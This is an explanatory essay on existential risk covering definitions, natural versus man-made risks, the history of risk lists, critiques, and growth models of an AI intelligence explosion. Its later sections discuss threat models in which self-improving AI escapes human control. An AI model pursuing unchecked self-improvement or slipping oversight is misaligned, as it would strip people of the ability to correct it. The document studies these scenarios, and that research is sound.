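# Self-enhancing AI, designer pathogens and nanotechnology as existential risks to long-term human development

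## What counts as an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war and climate change are the familiar candidates. Writers on the subject often add three technologies: artificial intelligence (AI) that improves AI, designer pathogens (disease agents that someone has deliberately altered or built), and molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that would build things by placing molecules precisely). Whether any of these qualifies depends on the evidence about the technology and on how broadly "existential" is defined. The definition above could exclude a war that killed billions of people, if humanity could still recover, and include a change of government that killed nobody, if it permanently and drastically reduced humanity's potential.

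### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He classified risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and by whether the victims can recover (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that "terminal" is an awkward word here, because the definition includes events that people survive. Bostrom himself gives a life sentence in prison as an example of a terminal outcome for one person.

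Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the substance of the definition and divided existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, his term for productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, because civilization collapses for good, levels off, or goes on collapsing and rebuilding.
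- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity in a form that yields little of the value it could have had, and nobody can put it right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity in good order and later loses its prospects anyway.

He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* by a descendant species need not be a catastrophe. He also concedes that the concept is partly moral, because calling a future "flawed", unlike establishing that people have died out, requires a judgment about what would have been good.

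*What are existential risks (x-risks)?* quotes a shorter definition from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". In an interview with Andy Fitch about Ord's book *The Precipice*, he gave two examples besides extinction. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, which he calls a world in chains, a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can escape its rule.

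The argument for counting only permanent losses as existential goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. He believed most people think the opposite. Bostrom estimated the loss from extinction at about 10^16 lives of normal length, assuming a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. The argument is less convincing to anyone who gives little weight to people not yet born. It also assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually rebuild.

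A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover, so the category is much wider than existential risk. Usage varies, however. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Seth Baum (2022) uses the term only for catastrophes that would significantly reduce the long-term expected value of civilization. He includes a long delay in expansion into space, which Bostrom would mostly leave out.

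Extinction and collapse are also distinct. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a disaster would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone, in all the environments people inhabit, and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Collapse is a large, lasting loss of population, production and institutions across the world, and it is existential only if the world never recovers. Baum compares catastrophes by dividing the expected long-run loss from each by the expected loss from extinction. For collapse, this ratio is near zero if survivors almost always rebuild and approaches one if they rarely do. Baum notes that researchers have done little analysis of this ratio for collapse.

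Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without itself causing one. His example in the Fitch interview is war between great powers, which was the background to the building of the atomic bomb. He also thinks climate change matters more as a risk factor than as a direct threat to human survival.

### Natural and anthropogenic risks

Existential risks can be natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, or anthropogenic, meaning that human activity creates them. Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test the first anthropogenic existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know the fear was groundless, but he still counts the test as a risk because people have to act on the probabilities their evidence supports at the time.

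Humanity's long survival can be used to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk has been constant, at a rate μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, set t at 200,000 years, a conservative age for *Homo sapiens*. With an annual risk of about 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would have been roughly one in a million, so they treat any higher rate as all but excluded. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so higher rates are unlikely but not ruled out. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten bound to 1 in 870,000 per year.

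Any species that does this calculation will find that it has survived so far, which could bias the result. In the simplest model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, the ability to do science arises by chance, early or late, and correcting for this bias changes the result by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few lineages that survived long enough to do science would mostly be those that developed it quickly, so they would have short histories, whereas humans have a long one. The bound fails only if science nearly always takes a long and roughly fixed time to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, since biological and cultural change involves a good deal of luck.

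This reassurance does not extend to new dangers. The same formula, applied to the 81 years since 1945, excludes only annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35 by the one-in-ten standard. That limit is high because the record is short, and it is not evidence that nuclear weapons are that dangerous. Baum makes a similar comparison using a rule of thumb that puts the annual probability of an event that has not happened in n years at 1/(3n). It gives about 2 in a million for natural extinction and about 4 in 1,000 for nuclear weapons after 77 years. These figures differ only because the two records differ in length. An argument that man-made risks are actually larger has to be based on how the particular technologies work.

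Baum also objects that 200,000 years of human survival is evidence about extinction but very weak evidence about collapse, because civilization of any kind is only about 10,000 years old and the present interconnected one is far younger. An eruption that foragers could survive might still bring down the systems that feed billions of people. His objection seems right, and it means that the low figures above bound only the risk of extinction, which is one of the ways a natural event could be existential.

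### State risks and transition risks

A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as a particular condition does. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year that they exist brings another chance of their use. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a "step risk", is a danger that humanity faces once, while going through a change. The standard example is the arrival of AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything.

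If a state risk has a constant probability p per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, which Bostrom converts to 9.5% over a century. No such formula applies to a transition risk. Doubling the length of a transition does not in general double the danger, and may reduce it if people use the time well.

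This matters for policy because, according to the EA Forum entry, a state risk gives some reason to hurry, since every year of exposure adds to the total, whereas a transition risk gives no default reason to hurry or delay. The two can conflict when a new technology might end an old danger. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk of AI, which was an argument for patience. More recently, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked what timing would be best for people now alive, and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that basis, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But the calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss is most of what makes a catastrophe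 existential.

This division only partly matches the one between natural and man-made risks. Natural risks are typically state risks, but so is the risk from nuclear arsenals, which are man-made. A single technology can also carry both kinds of risk. The first superhuman AI might prove safe, but other people might go on building more of them, each with its own chance of going wrong.

### What "long-term human development" can mean

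All these definitions refer to humanity's potential, which people measure in different ways. The simplest measure is survival. Another is technological maturity in Bostrom's sense. A third is energy use, which the Kardashev scale uses to rank civilizations. A fourth is how good the future is, however one understands "good". A civilization can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Bostrom imagines machines that replace biological people and have no conscious experience. Their civilization might be rich and technologically mature even though nobody in it could enjoy anything.

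Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, treat the future as a curve that plots some attribute of civilization, not chosen at the start, against time for as long as civilization could exist. They describe four broad types of trajectory. In a status quo trajectory, civilization stays recognizably like today's. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. In a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course. In an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond its home planet. They include any civilization that traces back to the present human population, even one led by engineered beings.

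The types overlap. A breakthrough in AI could lead to space settlement or to catastrophe, so "technological transformation" is a neutral label. A catastrophe trajectory may end in extinction or in full recovery, so the category is broader than existential catastrophe. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, partly because of slow astronomical processes. If they are right, humanity probably cannot preserve the present world indefinitely.

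They also show how much depends on ethics. A population curve is of little use to someone who cares about average wellbeing, and someone who puts the prevention of suffering first might regard population growth as bad. Even total utilitarians, who count all welfare equally whenever it occurs, could prioritize preventing extinction, preventing permanent collapse, or speeding up technology and space settlement. They might also focus on improving life now if the distant effects of their actions are too hard to predict.

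### Three test cases

A war that killed half of humanity, some four billion people, would be the worst event in recorded history and a global catastrophe on any definition, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom says the same of a world war with conventional weapons and of a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, because humanity could recover from either, horrible as both would be. However, this classification depends on knowing what happened after the war. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether the definition should depend on what actually follows an event or on what one could expect when it happened. If the survivors had faced a 5% chance of never recovering, the war carried an existential risk, even though no existential catastrophe followed.

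A stable world tyranny is harder to classify. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime with perfect surveillance that rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If "existential" meant only extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe, even though nearly everything worth having was lost when the regime took hold. Bostrom's definition, which also covers permanent losses short of extinction, correctly identifies the regime's takeover as the catastrophe. The paper then changes the case so that there is a slight chance of escape, and Bostrom's definition no longer gives a clear answer. Excluding the regime would leave out the kind of event the definition was meant to cover, but if the regime counts and people later escape, the loss was not permanent.

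To solve this problem, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The tyranny then counts as a catastrophe from the day it begins, and a later escape is a separate event, a large gain in expected value that they call an existential eucatastrophe. This definition handles the case well, but applying it requires estimating probabilities and deciding what is valuable, and they do not say how large a "large fraction" is. In most cases the older definition is simpler to use and gives the same result.

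In the last case, technology stops advancing for a thousand years and then resumes. For Bostrom this is clearly a setback and not an existential risk, since he counts only permanent stagnation as existential and calls even a delay of several million years "brief" on the relevant scale. The Earth may stay habitable for a million times as long as this standstill. In his 2002 paper, however, Bostrom raised but did not settle the possibility that a good future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive. If it does, even an eighty-year delay would count as existential, because nearly all of those people would have died.

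Humanity would also have to survive the standstill, during which it would still face state risks such as existing arsenals. If these risks together carried the Stern Review's 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the chance of extinction before progress resumed would be about 63%.

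## Why these technologies are grouped with nuclear war and climate change

People worried about nuclear war and climate change for decades before anyone listed them with self-enhancing AI, designer pathogens and molecular nanotechnology. Writers compiled the combined list between 2000 and 2008, and it has kept changing since. It left out climate change at first, and nanotechnology, once at the top, has almost disappeared from it.

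### Joy's argument from self-replication

Joy (2000) warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine *Wired* that brought the three technologies to a wide audience as a group. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He used "robotics" to mean intelligent machines that could make improved copies of themselves, which is close to self-enhancing AI.

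Joy's main argument is that a self-replicating machine or organism, unlike a bomb, which explodes once, can make more of itself, so the final damage need not depend on how much somebody released. A single copy that doubled every hour and met no obstacle would become more than eight billion in 33 hours. Joy had spent much of his career on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables machines or takes down a network, and he feared the same process in the physical world.

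Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals or small groups could cause destruction that once took a state. Government laboratories had built most of the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were developing these technologies for profit, which made it hard to separate dangerous work from useful work.

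The copying argument is sound, and pathogens already copy themselves, but it doesn't establish where the copying would stop. Real replicators run out of hosts, materials or energy, and people fight back. The claim that knowledge alone would be enough is weaker, because someone who knows how to make a thing may still lack the skill and equipment. Joy also thought the breakthrough to molecular nanotechnology was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not come.

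Joy rejected defensive shields as a solution. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had popularized molecular nanotechnology, proposed a kind of immune system made of protective nanomachines, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself. He wanted relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of some of the knowledge behind them. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 convention banned them. The precedent is imperfect, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly kept making them.

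Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed that self-replication poses a profound challenge. But they argued that technological predictions focus on the technology and ignore the society around it, which makes threats look too large, solutions too small, and the path ahead unavoidable. On nanotechnology, at least, the last 25 years have supported their view more than Joy's.

### How the list changed

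Joy used nuclear weapons mainly as a contrast, and climate change played no real part in his argument. Bostrom's 2002 paper put all five dangers on one list. He ranked eleven ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by how likely he thought each was. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. Runaway global warming came last, just below asteroids. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, not a firm claim.

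The paper's origin may help explain why nanotechnology came first. Bostrom mentioned in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* that the paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology.

The astronomer Martin Rees covered much of the same ground in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he gave civilization even odds of getting through the century without a severe setback. He put more weight on biology than Bostrom had, and on mistakes ("bioerror") as well as malice ("bioterror"). In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published a book of that name, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book set a much lower threshold than extinction, counting events that killed ten million people, so climate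 change clearly qualified and had its own chapter. The editors classed nanotechnology with nuclear war as a risk from hostile acts, and AI as a risk from unintended consequences.

By 2015 the list had a longer and more official form. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015) sorted its twelve risks into four groups:

- Current risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse.
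- Risks from outside, which it calls exogenic: a major asteroid impact and a supervolcano.
- Emerging risks: synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences.
- Global policy risk: bad global governance in the future.

Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, its main authors, excluded dangers with limited impact (such as tsunamis), dangers that nobody can do anything about (such as nearby gamma-ray bursts), and dangers that other entries already covered. The second exclusion means that a place on the list depended partly on whether action could help. Six years later, the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) still had a full chapter on AI but gave nanotechnology about two pages near the end, between entries on a black hole and quantum computing.

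In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leading AI scientists and company heads. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement in full. It does not mention climate change or nanotechnology. The signatories were concerned with AI in particular, and they compared it to two dangers readers already accept so that readers would take it as seriously.

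The RAND Corporation, a research organization, assessed global catastrophic risks for the US government in 2024, after Congress required such an assessment. Its report has chapters on asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, but none on nanotechnology.

The most recent of these lists accompanies the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the University of Chicago, introduced the Clock in 1947. When Joy wrote, the hands stood at nine minutes to midnight and reflected only nuclear danger. A board of experts now sets them every year. In January 2026 it moved them from 89 seconds to 85, the closest they have ever been to midnight (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds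 to midnight*, 2026). The setting is a collective judgment and cannot be converted into a probability. The Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps the most dangerous weeks of the Cold War.

The 2026 statement covers nuclear war, climate change, biology and AI, and again omits nanotechnology. Its biological section begins with "mirror life", which scientists from nine countries warned about in December 2024. A mirror cell would be built from mirror images of the molecules found in living things. It might escape the normal controls on growth, multiply, and spread through all ecosystems. Joy's argument about self-replication applies here too, although he and Drexler had imagined a machine rather than a cell. The passage on AI covers military use, unreliable output and disinformation, but not AI that improves AI. The board also names nationalistic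 autocracy as a "threat accelerant", which Ord would call a risk factor.

### The argument for grouping, premise by premise

Joy, Bostrom and the Bulletin each supply part of the case for treating these dangers together. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. People create the danger, so people could prevent it.
2. The harm could be global.
3. Nothing of the kind has happened before, so nobody can learn from experience.
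4. Some of the dangerous agents copy themselves.
5. More people gain access as the technology matures.

The conclusion is that societies have to anticipate these dangers and prevent them together, because reacting afterwards would come too late.

| Premise | Self-enhancing AI | Designer pathogens | Molecular nanotechnology | Nuclear war | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man-made | Yes | Yes, though natural pandemics also happen | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the actions of billions of people |
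| Could be global | Yes, if AI gained enough power | Yes, if one spread far and killed many | Yes, if the machines are possible | Yes, partly through effects on climate and food | Yes |
| No track record | None for AI beyond human control, some for weaker systems | Partial: natural pandemics and laboratory accidents | None | Partial: two bombs used in war, near misses, no large exchange | Largely false: warming is under way and scientists measure it |
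| Copies itself | Yes, where it finds suitable hardware | Yes | In some proposed designs | No | No, though feedbacks can amplify warming |
| Access widens | Partly: costly to train, cheap to copy | Yes | Unknown | Slowly: nine states after eight decades | Does not fit: no small group could cause it |

The first two premises hold for all five, but they are weak on their own because a worldwide economic depression would also satisfy them. People do not always control what they create, so a man-made danger is not necessarily preventable, although the Bulletin describes its guiding belief about such dangers as "because humans created them, we can control them". Carbon dioxide stays in the air long after someone emits it, and Joy made a similar point about ideas, which nobody can withdraw once they have spread.

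Pamlin and Armstrong are more cautious about the second premise than their title suggests. They write that none of their twelve risks is likely to cause the worst outcome directly, and that some physically cannot. But each could push social and ecological systems past the point where they remain stable, and much worse might follow. This makes the grouping easier to defend, since a risk need not be able to kill everyone by itself to be included. However, the danger of each risk is harder to assess because it depends so much on other conditions at the time.

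Bostrom argued that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that this method fails when there is no chance to recover from the first error. He added that markets undersupply protection against existential risks because everyone benefits from it, including those who pay nothing. The World Economic Forum said in its *Global Risks Report* for 2015 that new capabilities in synthetic biology and AI bring risks that nobody can fully assess in a laboratory, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge highlighted this point.

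No existential catastrophe has happened, though, so the premise is strictly true of all of them. It is more useful to compare how much people can learn from smaller or earlier cases, which differs widely among the five risks. Climate scientists have long records, tested models and a change they can watch as it happens. Policymakers can still respond too slowly, but they do get feedback. Researchers have nothing comparable to observe for molecular nanotechnology.

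Joy's case rests mostly on the fourth and fifth premises, which are the ones that fit nuclear weapons and climate change worst. Nuclear weapons do not reproduce, so a state has to build each one. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine states have them, largely because the materials are so hard to make. Climate change is neither sudden nor the act of a small group. Both premises hold for pathogens, and AI may be widening access to them faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) lists AI tools that make known biological agents easier to access among its four main concerns.

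AI is a mixed case because few organizations can afford to train the most capable models, but anyone who obtains a finished one can copy it cheaply. Both premises are predictions in the case of nanotechnology. Bostrom expected that building dangerous nanomachines would require neither rare isotopes nor a large factory, which would make the technology harder to regulate than nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that designers could avoid self-replication.

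The list rests on two arguments. The first applies to all five dangers and supports studying them together and cooperating across borders. The second is that a small number of people could start something nobody could stop, which applies to pathogens and perhaps to AI and nanotechnology. It is a mistake to extend the urgency of the second argument to the whole list.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

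Bostrom later proposed a framework that handles these differences better. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he thinks owes more to luck than to care. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting mass destruction.

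Bostrom describes several kinds of black ball. One makes mass destruction easy. If physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with household materials, he argues, some individual would sooner or later have destroyed a city, and others would have followed. A second kind gives powerful states a strong incentive to strike first. With a third, very many people each do a little harm and none has a reason to stop, as would happen if global warming were much more severe. He also includes technologies whose danger nobody suspects until someone uses them.

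Nuclear war and climate change can be grouped together because both are failures of coordination, among a few states for nuclear war and among billions of people for climate change. Neither threat depends on a technology that copies itself or on a lone attacker. Designer pathogens belong mainly with weapons that are easy for a lone attacker to obtain. Nanotechnology might belong there too, or with technologies that encourage a first strike, since Bostrom warned in a 2002 paper that two rivals with advanced nanotechnology might race to arm and each be tempted to attack first.

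The remedies are much more contentious. Bostrom considered countering easily made weapons with preventive policing strong enough to stop nearly any individual, which might require constant surveillance of everyone. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Bostrom acknowledged this danger and said he was describing what would be necessary if the hypothesis were true. Cremer and Kemp answer that he published in a policy journal and took the idea to a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, so readers should not treat it as a mere thought experiment. Their worry about a takeover seems reasonable, especially as Bostrom counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. But it is an objection to the remedy, and neither the urn metaphor nor the record so far can settle whether the urn contains such a ball.

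### Does the list flatter speculation?

Cremer and Kemp argue more broadly that researchers who look for the one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction". Data constrain what anyone can plausibly claim about future AI much less than they do for climate change, so it is easier to tell a complete story in which AI causes extinction, and harder to rule it out. The less certain danger can then rank above the better established one. Bostrom's 2002 list follows this pattern, with the simulation scenario in third place and warming at the bottom. Cremer and Kemp also cite Ord, who ranks AI as the largest risk of the coming century and concedes that the case for it is the most speculative in his book.

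Some researchers think we should ask how much a process raises the chance of extinction, given the world's current weaknesses, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Their example is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The plan might look fairly safe on its own, but if a war or an eruption stopped the spraying for long, the warming it had masked would return quickly, on top of the first disaster. A list of separate hazards easily misses such combinations.

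The criticism is strong against ranking the risks but weaker against simply listing them together. The 2015 report opens its list with climate change, and the Bulletin gives it a full share of its statement. Cremer and Kemp also wrote before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when there was much less evidence about what AI systems can do. Their criticism is still as strong against nanotechnology, where the machines remain a proposal. They suggest a plausibility threshold to keep highly improbable dangers from absorbing attention. Recent editors seem to have applied a similar test when they dropped nanotechnology.

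*Big bang, low bar* (2024) defends attention to speculative risks with a standard principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. By this principle, uncertainty about AI is no reason to leave it off a list of existential risks. But it is hard to know where to stop applying the principle. Cremer and Kemp recall the philosophers' story of a man who claims to be a wizard and promises Pascal a quadrillion happy days or more in return for his wallet. If a large enough stake outweighs any improbability, Pascal should hand it over. Both sides could accept some lower limit on probability, but they would disagree about which dangers fall below it, and there is little data to settle that for a technology without a track record.

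Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of treating dangerous technologies as inevitable. They ask why so few researchers discuss stopping these technologies if most of the risk comes from inventions that don't yet exist. They point to the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. Joy is an exception, since his main proposal was relinquishment.

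### Does it distract from present harm?

A related objection is that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, as a 2023 *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* urged. Such critics worry about biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. Some add that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws scrutiny away from what their products do now.

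Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about existential risk have this effect on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be, though not every experiment included all three measures.

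Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and in the first experiment people rated AI as slightly more capable of immediate harm after reading them. Every group, including the control group, rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

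One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. The evidence therefore leans clearly against distraction, but it comes from people who answered questions immediately after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

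In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes further than the experiments allow, because they measured opinions. A legislature with room for one AI bill, or a newspaper with room for one story, still has to choose between present and long-term risks.

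Extinction stories may also attract little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these stories have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Distraction is a sharper problem for funding than for opinion, because a funder can spend each dollar only once. Cremer and Kemp calculated that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. These sums show one donor's priorities. To show that they drew money away from other problems, a critic would also need to know what the donor would otherwise have funded, which might not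 have been work on biased algorithms.

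## How self-enhancing AI could become an existential risk

The argument that self-enhancing AI is an existential risk has two steps. The first is that AI that improves AI could lead to a very fast rise in capability, known as an intelligence explosion. The second is that this rise could lead to a catastrophe. Each step needs its own evidence, because an explosion could produce AI that does what people want, and people could also lose control of AI after decades of slow progress. Speed makes a catastrophe more likely mainly by leaving less time to notice and fix mistakes.

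### From self-improvement to an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good began the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

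Good's argument makes a feedback loop plausible but does not establish how fast it would run. If the first machine added ten points on some measure of intelligence, the second added five, and each later machine added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twenty points. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can also break down, because better general performance may not help with the particular research tasks that hold up progress, and more research may not yield better systems.

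In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. While people do most of the work, the effort grows slowly. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does most of the work on itself, so the effort grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in effort and improvement continues at a steady rate. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is a good way to think about how fast a system would improve, but it can't be used to predict the speed,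 because there are no agreed units for either quantity.

### A growth model with numbers

Economists have a model of an intelligence explosion that they can estimate from data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain it for policymakers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. The model depends on one number, r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total research done so far doubles, capability doubles r times. Capability here means software quality, which determines how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of computer chips.

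Suppose AI does all the research, and ignore the waste that occurs when researchers duplicate each other's work. One doubling of total research multiplies capability, and therefore the automated workforce, by 2^r. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it lasts 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the first five go like this:

| Case | Length of each doubling, in months | Total | Capability at the end |
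|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 135 months | 5.7 times the start |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months | 32 times |
| r = 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months | 181 times |
| r = 1.5, but experiments limit research to ten times its starting rate | 12, 8.5, 8.3, 16.4, 32.8 | 78 months | 181 times |

If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI keeps improving itself. If r is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the third row infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, which is physically impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

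They cite estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it down. However, for two of the three areas, the plausible range for r extends below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other published estimates, including one of 0.83 from computer chess.

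These estimates may be too high because they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the measured software gains may have depended on more chips. They may also be too low, because most of them leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly concludes from an earlier set of estimates that the returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

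### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad's main objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) include diminishing returns. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further gain takes more effort. Computer chips are the standard example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

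The growth model already includes this effect, because r is low when good ideas run out quickly. Defenders of the explosion argument reply that an automated workforce could grow much faster than a human one, fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. This is a good reason to doubt that diminishing returns rule out an explosion. But it doesn't show that the workforce would grow fast enough to offset them, and at the chess estimate of 0.83 it would not.

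Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, criticizes the simple model for a different reason. The model treats research ability as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does on tasks it can already perform with a given amount of computing, from capability, which in his model means the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

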